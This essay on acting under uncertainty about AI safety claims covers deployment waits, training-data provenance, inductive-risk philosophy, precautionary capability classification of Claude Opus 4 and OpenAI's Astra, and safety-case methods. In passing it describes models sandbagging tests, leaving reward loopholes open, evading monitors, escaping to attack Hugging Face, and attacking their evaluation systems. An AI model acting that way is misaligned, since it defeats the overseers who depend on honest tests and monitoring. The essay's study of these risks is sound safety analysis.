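AI developers make working assumptions of this kind whenever they use one model to build or test another. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used an intermediate version of its reasoning model to write about 600,000 worked answers to train the final version. An older model judged whether some of these answers matched the known solutions. Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one model to play the users and tools in a staged conversation, and another to score how the tested model behaved. If the model that writes the training data has a bad habit, its successor may learn it. If the judge overlooks some kind of misbehaviour, it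 will give models that misbehave in that way scores that are too favourable.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now produce most of the code and do a good deal of the research at the big AI developers, though four years earlier they could hardly program at all. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can take on a well-defined task that would occupy a skilled researcher for a few days.

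Some of this work affects training directly. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's training guidelines, describes how agents find and repair flawed environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The repairs are meant to stop a model from earning high scores by cheating. An agent that missed certain loopholes, or left them open on purpose, would help its successor learn to cheat.

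A developer who calls the helper "safe" may be relying on a report about something else. M's 300 failures on the test network are no reason to trust it to grade answers honestly. The report may also have been written with customers in mind. The risk assessment in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers released models. It covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks from a model getting around oversight. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring. Internal models need this attention because OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the worst intrusion the company has found mainly to a research model that only its staff used.

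### The 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait gives testers a chance to find problems before that research comes to depend on the model. The commitment still allows other uses, including safety research.

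Amodei has proposed a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, for AI companies in general. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote him calling it "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, they estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The delays are short because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

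These criticisms treat the wait as a way of slowing AI progress. As a check on a working assumption, the wait is useful only if testers examine the model during those 14 days, and even good testers may need longer. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90, because some problems are hard to find quickly, such as those that arise in swarms of agents or during very long tasks.

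Under the same proposal, a developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, before the waiting period begins. Until the period ends, staff could use that version only for safety testing. The hash prevents a developer from testing one version and then building on another. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of a named version, but only to respond to a specific incident.

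In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton wants a stricter rule that would let companies use only publicly released models for internal research. Outsiders would then have a chance to find a model's faults before its developer built much on it. But the rule would also give the developer a strong reason to release the model early.

### Tracing later uses

If a helper model turns out to be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend, the developers have to find everything it contributed to. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to 卜, the guidelines also call for tamper-proof records of what agents do in training, evaluations and internal use, so that investigators can trace an incident.

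With such records, an investigator can start from something that went wrong and work back to the session that caused it. Anyone who has used the model's output also needs to trace forwards, from the model to every data set, grade and piece of code it produced. Otherwise a company could withdraw the model but keep training other models on its answers.

Suppose M writes 40,000 training examples, which engineers mix with two million others and use to train M's successor. If M's examples turn out to be faulty, the engineers can find and remove all 40,000 in minutes, as long as each one is labeled with the version of M that wrote it. Without labels, they have to throw out the whole collection or keep the bad examples. Even with labels, the successor has already learned from the examples, so the engineers would still have to retrain it or test it for the fault.

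A company probably can't trace everything M has influenced. Another model may have rewritten M's examples and dropped the labels, or a researcher may have changed her plans after reading a suggestion from M and never mentioned it. The company can still trace the files that go into training and evaluation, where a hidden fault is most likely to spread to other models.

### Keeping a record of the assumption

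Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by writing down their assumptions before they start. Here is a possible record for the labelling project, with invented details.

| Entry | The labelling project |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The tested version of M, with the tested prompts and tools, succeeds in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts on the test network. The researcher's confidence at the start is 0.5 |
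| Purpose | To label 5,000 sessions "failed" without checking each one, and train a program to tell failed intrusions from successful ones |
| What depends on it | The labels, the program, and any later work that uses either |
| What would end it | A change to M, its prompts or its tools; three or more break-ins in a random sample of 100 sessions; or six months, whichever comes first |
| Who checks | A colleague from another team, who reads the sample and reviews the record every month |

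An assumption can be good enough for one use and bad for another. If M's true success rate is 1 in 200, the company's claim is correct, but about 25 of the 5,000 sessions contain break-ins that the researcher has labelled "failed". Those errors hardly matter if staff use the program to sort old logs. But if another team uses it to count break-ins by M's successor, the count could be badly wrong, because the program may have learned from those 25 sessions to classify M's successful method as a failure. A successor that used the same method would then get a low score, and a new report might then claim that it can't break in.

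The researcher can use the list of what depends on the assumption to see whom to warn. He should decide what would make him drop the assumption before he has worked on the project for months, since afterwards he will be tempted to explain bad news away. Even a fair rule will sometimes raise a false alarm. If M's rate were exactly 1 in 100, a sample of 100 sessions would contain three or more break-ins about 8% of the time, so the colleague should read more sessions before abandoning the project. OpenAI's guidelines apply a similar rule to training runs. 卜 reports that they require a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case.

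The person who checks should have nothing to lose if the project stops. Under the same guidelines, a second team member looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report. This helps, but a teammate often has the same deadline. Outsiders may see more if they have enough access. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that in Anthropic's own reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei gave this as a reason for placing outside evaluators inside the company.

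A researcher doesn't have to understand everything he relies on. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a decision-maker list what she doesn't understand and note beside each item whether her decision depends on it. She can leave a gap that doesn't affect her decision. Otherwise she has to fill it, explain why she is justified in trusting someone else's understanding, or hold off deciding. The labelling researcher could use the same kind of list. He may not know how the test network simulates its email server, and that is fine as long as he has good reason to trust the engineer who built it.

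### Assumptions that turn into beliefs

One objection is that nobody can keep up this discipline for long, because people who rely on an assumption for months come to believe it, even without new evidence. An experiment that Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino published in 1977 gives this some support. In three sessions two weeks apart, students rated how likely various plausible statements were to be true. They gave higher ratings to statements they had seen before, whether or not those statements were true. A researcher who reads "M almost never succeeds" at the top of his project file every morning could be affected in the same way.

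Other people can also mistake a researcher's working assumption for a finding. Suppose the researcher writes in a paper, "We assume that M succeeds in fewer than 1 attempt in 100." A colleague cites the paper for M's success rate and leaves out "We assume." A third person finds the same figure in both papers and takes this for independent confirmation. AI agents may speed this up by copying the figure into many more documents than people would have time to check. Barrett and colleagues warn that documents written with AI can look coherent when nobody really understands what is in them. They suggest asking whether people acknowledge a doubt in one part of a case and then ignore it in the rest.

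But long use can sometimes justify more confidence, if a false claim would probably have caused trouble that somebody would have noticed. Take the researcher who started her study at 0.856. If a false claim had a 50% chance of causing visible trouble, and a true one had none, then a study that ends without trouble should raise her confidence to:

0.856 / (0.856 + 0.144 × 0.5) = 0.922

If a false claim would never have caused visible trouble, her confidence should still be 0.856 at the end of the study, however many years it took. The labelling researcher is in the same position unless someone checks his sessions. The monthly sample provides that check. If M were succeeding in 3% of its sessions, a sample of 100 would contain at least one break-in about 95% of the time, so a few clean samples give him reason to be more confident in the claim.

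He should also write his confidence next to the claim each time he uses it, and change the number only when he can name the evidence for the change. This won't stop him from feeling more certain, but it gives his colleague a record to check. If the number rose from 0.5 to 0.8 over the summer and nobody had read any sessions, the colleague should put it back to 0.5.

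## When to act on a report without believing it

The labelling researcher risks only his own time. The director who approved a one-month trial of M put her customers' networks at risk, and she would have bet on the claim at only two to one. Whether she was right to approve it depends on what everyone stood to gain and lose, as well as on the evidence. In the mid-twentieth century, statisticians and philosophers argued about whether scientists who accept a hypothesis make the same kind of decision.

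### Accepting as a decision to act

The statistician Jerzy Neyman took the most radical view. In work he began with Egon Pearson around 1930, he treated a statistical test as a rule for behaviour. To him, accepting a hypothesis meant only deciding on one action rather than another, which doesn't require believing it. A good rule seldom leads to mistakes over many uses. M's company might adopt the rule "treat a model as succeeding less than 1% of the time if it fails 300 attempts in a row". A model that succeeded exactly 1% of the time would pass about 4.9% of such tests. This guarantee applies to the rule and doesn't give the probability that M itself passed wrongly.

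The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how strict such a rule should be is partly an ethical question. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner wrote that this depends on "the importance, in the typically ethical sense, of making a mistake". Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, retells Rudner's example of a drug that may contain a poison. We would want to be very confident that the dose is too small to kill anyone before accepting that it is, because a mistake could kill people. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science.

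Richard Jeffrey agreed that nobody can decide how much evidence is enough without weighing how bad a mistake would be. But in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he drew the opposite conclusion, that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a sample from a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The hypothesis that the whole batch is clean doesn't specify how the vaccine will be used. A scientist might be confident enough to inoculate pet monkeys with it but not children. If she accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all, she serves either the monkeys' vet or the children's doctor badly. Using the strictest standard for everyone doesn't solve this, because the monkeys would go without a vaccine that was good enough for them. Jeffrey would have her tell both the vet and the doctor the probability that the batch is clean and let each decide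 whether to use it.

People can act on probabilities without believing that a particular outcome will happen, even when the action is all or nothing. Suppose a man thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break. He can express this in the odds he offers on a bet, but if he skates, he has to trust the ice with his whole weight. Jeffrey points out that many bets are all or nothing too, since people at a race track take the odds on offer or leave them. The skater can still compare his options by multiplying the value of each outcome by his confidence in it. If the skating would be as good as a soaking would be bad, the 4-to-1 odds give skating a total of 4 − 1 = 3, against 0 for staying on the bank. He should skate, though he still thinks he has one chance in five of getting wet.

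Evaluators could quite easily follow Jeffrey's advice by reporting a probability and the assumptions behind it. A summary that reads "M cannot carry out a network intrusion" gives the same verdict to a hospital and to a hobbyist with a spare laptop. With the probability and assumptions, each could apply a standard suited to what they have at stake.

### Whether probabilities escape the problem

Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He said that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has probability p has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is p. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept that hypothesis than any other, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. He also admitted that his account looks little like real science. Textbooks on electrodynamics, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities.

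Daniel Steel has since developed Rudner's objection. To calculate a probability, a person needs a prior and a model of how the evidence came about. Steel argues that people accept these too, so the consequences of a mistake can legitimately influence which ones they choose. For M, the engineer's confidence of 0.856 allows for a 10% chance that the test was unsound. If she had allowed 20%, it would have been 0.761. She can't tell from the 300 failures which allowance is right, and the difference could decide whether the company uses M.

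Steel is right that she has to choose something, but she shouldn't let the consequences influence her choice. If she raises her doubt to 20% because a break-in would be terrible, and the director then demands extra confidence for the same reason, they have counted the danger twice. Nobody could then tell how much caution had gone into the decision. It would be better for her to give the director both figures and explain what evidence would decide between them.

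### Deciding what to believe

Isaac Levi objected to Rudner's argument in 1960 without giving up the idea that scientists accept hypotheses. Audi reports that Levi compared the retreat to probabilities to "crashing into Scylla to avoid Charybdis". In Levi's view, a person can accept a hypothesis without any practical aim, so accepting it isn't the same as choosing to act on it. Scientists do need a minimum standard of evidence, but it can come from the rules of inquiry they have committed to rather than from what they, or the people they work for, want to happen.

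Audi applies this to the drug. A scientist might accept that it is harmless and still oppose putting it into general use before further tests, though she would presumably take it herself in a life-or-death emergency. Audi writes that "one may embrace before one is ready to trust." The scientist has the same opinion of the drug in both cases but is considering a different action.

Audi also describes a problem with using a fixed probability as the standard for belief. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winning ticket, someone who believes anything at least 99.9% probable would believe of each ticket that it will lose, while also believing that one will win. A standard for action avoids this problem because each action can be assessed separately. A company that is 99.9% confident that any given customer won't need an emergency team can reasonably serve 1,000 customers and still pay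 for the team, since it should expect about one of them to need it.

Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, contends that Heather Douglas and Torsten Wilholt, two philosophers who endorse Rudner's conclusion, have refuted neither Jeffrey's objection nor Levi's. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, attack the two main premises of the argument from inductive risk. One premise is that science has no standards of its own for deciding non-arbitrarily when there is enough evidence. They reply that this adds nothing to the familiar point that any scientific claim might be wrong. A significance level such as 5% helps researchers decide whether a pattern in their data is real, but before they accept a scientific claim, they also need other kinds of evidence to eliminate rival explanations.

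The second premise is that social values can legitimately fill the gap. Uygun Tunç and Tunç think using values this way would weaken science, because people have no agreed way to settle disputes about values and may reach the conclusions they want.

Their point about significance levels is persuasive in M's case. The 95% bound deals only with bad luck, and judging how harmful a break-in would be wouldn't help the engineer rule out poor prompts or a model that holds back. But their argument doesn't solve the director's problem, because she has to approve or refuse the trial whatever the state of the evidence. They agree that practical decisions need a separate judgement.

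### How confident is confident enough

Suppose that acting on a claim brings a gain B if the claim is true and a loss L if it is false, both compared with not acting. If c is the director's confidence in the claim, her expected result from acting is:

cB − (1 − c)L

This is positive when c is greater than L/(L + B), so that fraction is the threshold her confidence must exceed. For Jeffrey's skater, L equals B, so the threshold is 0.5, and his odds of four to one give him a confidence of 0.8. On a colder day, when a soaking would be four times as bad as the skating would be good, the threshold would rise to 0.8 and he would have no reason to prefer either option.

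The table applies the rule to M, using the engineer's figure of 0.856. The gains and losses are invented, and B is the gain from using M without strong safeguards.

| Use of M | Gain if the claim is true | Loss if it is false | Confidence needed | Expected result at 0.856 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | B | 4B | 0.80 | +0.28B |
| Release with light safeguards | B | 100B | 0.99 | −13.5B |
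| Release with strong safeguards | 0.9B | 5B | 0.85 | +0.05B |

So the company may use M internally but shouldn't release it with light safeguards. The same person can approve the internal use and refuse the release without changing her mind about M. If she gives the claim a probability of 0.856, she should act on it whenever the loss if it is false would be less than about 5.9 times the gain if it is true (0.856 divided by 0.144).

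The company would struggle to reach 0.99 by testing. Even 3,000 failed attempts would leave the engineer at 0.90 unless she became less doubtful about the test. The last row shows the alternative of reducing the loss. In this example, strong safeguards cut the loss by 95% but annoy some customers, which reduces the gain by a tenth. Release is then just worthwhile, though a small error in any of the figures would reverse the answer. The safeguards also have to work if the claim is false. If M is good enough at deception to fail 300 attempts on purpose, it may also get past the monitor, and the loss would be much closer to 100B.

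L is an average over the ways the claim could be false, because a model that succeeds once in 50 attempts is less dangerous than one that succeeds in half of them. If the claim is false, there might be a 75% chance of a loss of 20B and a 25% chance of a loss of 340B, which makes L equal to 100B. A director who considered only the smaller loss would think she needed a confidence of 0.95 instead of 0.99.

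Following the rule can also mean acting on a claim that is probably false. Jeffrey finds this reasoning in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates defends looking for knowledge that people may be unable to find. If the knowledge is valuable enough, the search can be worthwhile even with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The rescuers at the collapsed mine can reason the same way.

### Where the rule fails

The rule needs a probability, and sometimes nobody can justify one. Suppose the engineer can say only that her confidence in the claim is between 0.60 and 0.95. The whole range is below 0.99, so the company still shouldn't release M with light safeguards. But the 0.80 needed for internal use falls inside the range, so the rule doesn't settle whether the company should use M internally.

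Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule for such cases, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. For M, this would rule out both internal use and release, because the worst outcome of doing nothing is always 0. It would also keep the skater off any ice that could conceivably break. Jeffrey calls minimax "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", because it chooses as if nature were an enemy who knew what we fear most. He accepts that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but says we lack an account of when it is.

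Cyberattacks may be one such situation, because criminals look for the customer and the setting in which a model can do the most harm. A company deciding about M should therefore give more weight to the worst cases than it would if break-ins happened at random.

Irreversible losses cause a different problem. The rule adds gains and losses together, which makes sense if a company can use the gains from good decisions to recover from a bad one. Suppose it releases ten models, each with a confidence of 0.995, above the 0.99 it needs. If the claims are independent, there is still a 4.9% chance that at least one is false. The company can use profits from the other nine models to pay for a stolen database, but those profits can't reverse deaths or a disaster that ends the company.

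L also depends on whether the company can undo its decision. If it can switch M off after the first break-in, L covers little more than that break-in, but if it has published M's weights, L has to include everything anyone does with them afterwards.

The rule also gives a misleading answer when outsiders bear the losses. Unlike the skater, the doctor who approves the vaccine is putting someone else at risk. Suppose a false claim about M would cost the company 3B in refunds and lost business and cost its customers 97B. If the company counts only its own losses, it needs a confidence of 0.75, so it releases M with a confidence of 0.856. If it also counted its customers' losses, it would need 0.99. More careful arithmetic won't correct this, so it also matters who is responsible for the decision.

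### Treating a model as dangerous

A company can also act on the claim that M is dangerous without believing it. Keeping M off the market loses the company B if M is harmless and avoids a loss of 100B if it isn't. By the same rule, the company should hold M back if its confidence that the claim "M is weak" is false exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. The engineer is 0.856 confident that the claim is true, which leaves 0.144 for the possibility that it is false, over 14 times the threshold. She can therefore think M is probably harmless and still insist that the company treat it as dangerous.

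This reasoning underlies precautionary classification, which Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" and was applying it "as a precautionary measure". It adds that Anthropic's policy allowed the company to "err on the side of caution".

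Anthropic had judged the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, improved less, and Anthropic judged that it didn't approach the threshold. So the company was responding to evidence about Opus 4, but didn't have enough to believe that the model had crossed the threshold.

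Anthropic had also decided to apply the protections to its next most advanced model before it knew whether they were necessary. It wanted to be ready in time and expected its first attempt to have faults that only practice would reveal. Neither reason depended on whether Opus 4 was dangerous. The protections also had fairly minor drawbacks. They included filters that blocked a narrow range of information about weapons, added moderate computing costs and sometimes stopped legitimate requests.

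A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. Both have the same protections on the day of release, but they can lose them for different reasons. Anthropic said that it might remove or adjust Opus 4's protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. It could hardly have said this about a model that it believed had passed.

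OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. The company treated it as having "High" biological capability, a level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said in its system card that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached this level, but had chosen a "precautionary approach". OpenAI had published its plans for stronger safeguards a month earlier, as its models neared the threshold.

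Nobody can rule out anything completely, so "cannot rule out" is informative only if the company has some probability in mind. Neither company gave one in these announcements, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic thought there was a 5% or a 50% chance that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Either probability might have justified the protections, but they would justify very different amounts of further testing.

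### From possible to believed

OpenAI's classification of Astra was precautionary at first and later became stronger. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", a conclusion the company had reached only the night before. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

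Some critics thought OpenAI was already late. In July, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. One critic quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) said that if the incident didn't reach Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

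Restricting Astra was expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. The pause was also a response to the Hugging Face incident, so not all of the cost was due to the classification. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. Because of these costs, a company needs more confidence before it restricts a model, but not much more if the possible harm is large. If OpenAI had thought there was only a 5% chance that Astra was at the Critical level, the restrictions would have been worthwhile as long as they prevented a loss more than 19 times their cost.

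After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) changed the wording on 1 September to "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Its training data might have included some of those flaws, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

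Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. When the browser opened a file Astra had prepared, the attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. Because these attacks succeeded, OpenAI didn't have to worry that weak prompts or a model holding back explained the results.

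OpenAI had therefore acted on the claim for more than three weeks before announcing that it believed the claim. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and also during development for one at the Critical level. If OpenAI had waited until it believed the claim, development would have continued for three more weeks without those safeguards. By September, many of the restrictions were in place, so believing the claim made less difference to the company's daily work, but it removed the hope that a few more tests would show the restrictions to be unnecessary.

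### What the December tests added

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published its own tests of Astra on Zero Energy, the harder simulated network mentioned earlier. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months building and securing the network with SpecterOps, a security company, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier test networks had a weak route built in for models to find, but Zero Energy had none. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished.

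Twelve successes out of 12 support a lower bound, just as M's 300 failures support an upper one. Solving p^12 = 0.05 gives p = 0.78, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably at least 78%. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, which most criminals could afford. Constantin also reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen on its networks before.

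The tests also filled a gap in OpenAI's evidence. The browser and operating system attacks best fit the part of the Critical threshold about exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems. Breaking into a whole network with no planted route is closer to the other part, about new kinds of attack from a high-level goal. This time the evidence came from a government institute, which said its results supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models.

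They don't show that Astra could do this to any company it chose. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Results were more mixed in another outside test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware. Astra solved 39% of the hard tasks, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any of the hardest, "Elite" tasks. Astra's successes still count despite its failures on the Elite tasks, because the threshold doesn't require a model to succeed against everything. But the threshold's terms "many" and "hardened" are vague enough that careful readers could disagree about exactly when Astra crossed it.

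### Restricting and permitting

Restricting a model requires very different evidence from permitting its use. Astra's successes were enough to justify treating it as dangerous. To release it, OpenAI also had to rely on a claim about safety, and in the same announcement it said it believed that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". At first, only a small group of testers would get access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

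The evidence for that claim was encouraging but less decisive. In tests of whether the models could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If ten different tricks each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, there would be a 59% chance that at least one got past Astra's own refusals. OpenAI also has separate filters and account monitoring to catch what the refusals miss. The release therefore depends on how well those layers work together, which the refusal rate doesn't measure.

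OpenAI also had to consider attacks that no user had asked for, so it built tests in which a model could try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of the tests that simulated the original evaluation, and GPT-6 Astra never did. These tests measure only behaviour, so they can't rule out that Astra behaved well because it suspected a test. OpenAI's system card for Astra lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment results.

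The December tests add little to the case for release because they were run with Astra's cyber safeguards off. They confirm that the safeguards are necessary but don't show that the safeguards work.

A mistaken restriction is usually easier to reverse than a mistaken release. Anthropic could remove the filters from Opus 4 in an afternoon if further tests showed that it didn't need them, but it couldn't take back a weapon recipe the model had already given someone. Restrictions also do harm, which should count in the decision. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including the work of people who find and repair security flaws. If the safeguards keep a defender from using the model to find a flaw before an attacker does, they cause some of the harm they were meant to prevent.

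A developer that adopts stricter protections as a precaution must also judge whether the model needs the next level up. Anthropic could put Opus 4 under ASL-3 without knowing whether the model was dangerous enough to need it, but its policy also required it to determine that the model didn't need the stricter ASL-4 protections. A decision described as precautionary may therefore rest on a claim of safety that deserves as much examination as any other.

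Companies also permit things without realizing they have made a decision. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had in effect acted on the claim that the model was too weak to need monitoring.

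Anthropic's policy at the time of Opus 4 guarded against this by changing the default. According to Anthropic, stronger protections applied to models that had reached a threshold and to those the company had "not yet determined" to be "sufficiently far below" it. Under the same policy, M's company would have had to apply the stronger protections to M from the start, and the 300 failures would have been part of an argument for relaxing them.

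## What the people who approve a model must do

The director who approved the trial of M didn't run any of the 300 attempts, and she couldn't have built the test network. Most people who approve AI models likewise rely on other people's work, usually with a deadline, and are responsible for the result. Since they can't check everything, they need to know which parts of a report they understand and whom they are trusting for the rest.

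### Four things to understand

A good safety case used to be decent evidence that somebody understood the system, because it was hard to write one otherwise. Barrett and colleagues warn that this may no longer be true, now that companies decide under time pressure and AI writes some of the documents. The method they published in August 2026 builds on Assurance 2.0 and adds a requirement to show that the person making the decision understands it. She has to understand four things:

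- the argument and evidence that the system is safe enough
- the system itself and the setting in which people will use it
- the decision, including what it is for and what follows if it is wrong
- why the company is making this decision rather than a different one

The director might know everything else about the trial of M and still get the last item wrong. Perhaps the customers only want M to read their security logs, and a version with no network access would do. Even a perfect safety case for the full trial would not show that the full trial was needed.

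She then writes a personal understanding statement, which is a small safety case about herself. She has to support a top-level claim of the form "My understanding is sufficient to make decision ...". For each of the four things, she should be able to trace the reasoning, explain it in her own words, predict how it would change if something else changed, raise serious objections, and say how the case would have to change to support the decision. Some of the proposed tests are deliberately difficult, such as defending the case without help from AI or dealing with a plausible AI-written argument that contains a logical flaw.

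Barrett and colleagues suspect that the ability to predict is particularly important. Suppose somebody asks the director what would change if M's trial grew from twenty customers to two hundred. She should answer that the evidence about M would be the same, but her reason for approving the trial might not hold, because the monitoring team might be too busy to switch M off within minutes. If she replies only that the test results still stand, she hasn't understood what her decision depends on.

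### Trusting someone else's understanding

Nobody could do all this for every part of a large safety case, so the method lets a decision-maker treat each part in one of two ways. She has direct grasp of a part if she can reconstruct and defend it herself. If she can't, she can rely on warranted deference, provided she knows what the part contributes and has good reasons to trust the people who produced it. She has to write those reasons down.

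Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) discusses what reasons a layperson might have to trust an expert. The layperson can look at how well the expert answers critics, whether other experts agree, what credentials she has, whether she has a stake in the answer, and how often she has been right before. Agreement counts for much less if the other experts are just following the first one. M's director could check whether the engineer correctly predicted the test results of earlier models, and whether her bonus depends on the release.

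A chief executive may trust the head of technology, who trusts the head of research, who trusts the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how the chief executive could show that her trust is justified. If each person has an 80% chance of passing on an important caveat, it reaches the chief executive only 51% of the time (0.8^3). The director can avoid most of that loss by talking for an hour with the engineer who read M's logs.

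The statement also lists the gaps in her understanding. Here is part of an example for the trial of M, with invented details.

| What the director doesn't fully understand | Her grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to derive the upper bound exactly | Its role only | No, only the result matters | Records the gap and moves on |
| Why the engineers chose that time limit | Partial | Yes, because customers may let M run overnight | Asks for longer attempts before the trial starts |
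| How the monitor recognises an intrusion | Its role only | Yes | Defers to the security team, whose monitor caught 48 of 50 staged intrusions |
| Whether M held back during the test | None | Yes, and nobody at the company can tell her | Changes the decision, from a full release to a trial she can stop within minutes |

The approver should also record any general unease about the case. Barrett and colleagues use unease as a prompt to look for something that the case doesn't properly address, such as an awkward fact or an unexamined assumption. If the unease remains after the search, it becomes a defeater that somebody has to answer.

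### What the two trials found

Barrett and colleagues tried the method twice. In the main trial, a team of four spent twelve weeks on the fictional robotics company, playing both experts and decision-makers. The company's chief executive wanted to use a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5, and the team hoped to reuse DeepMind's argument that its models couldn't do severe harm by scheming.

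The argument didn't fit because DeepMind had made it for use inside Google, with Google's own oversight. The team also took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, while the robotics company wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million. The team couldn't build an adequate case for deploying the agent, so it considered instead whether the company should invest in more controls and evidence. When the team compared its case with official British guidance on employees who turn against their employer, it found that nobody had considered whether the agent might influence staff or help a malicious outsider reach the company's data.

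In the other trial, the team only sketched how the method would apply to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about superhuman AI. Because so much was uncertain, the case had to cover a general class of systems and rely more on theory and indirect evidence.

The trials give some evidence that the method improves safety cases, but almost none that a director who completes the statement understands a case better than one who doesn't, because nobody has taken the tests of understanding yet. The people who judged the method had also helped to develop it. Still, it is encouraging that team members who wrote statements discovered gaps in their understanding of a case they had worked on themselves, since a director who has one afternoon to read it will probably have more gaps.

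### OpenAI's rules for training runs

Even if a director understands a report well, the company still has to decide who can refuse approval. OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 address this for reinforcement learning runs on its most advanced models. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" for this work and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

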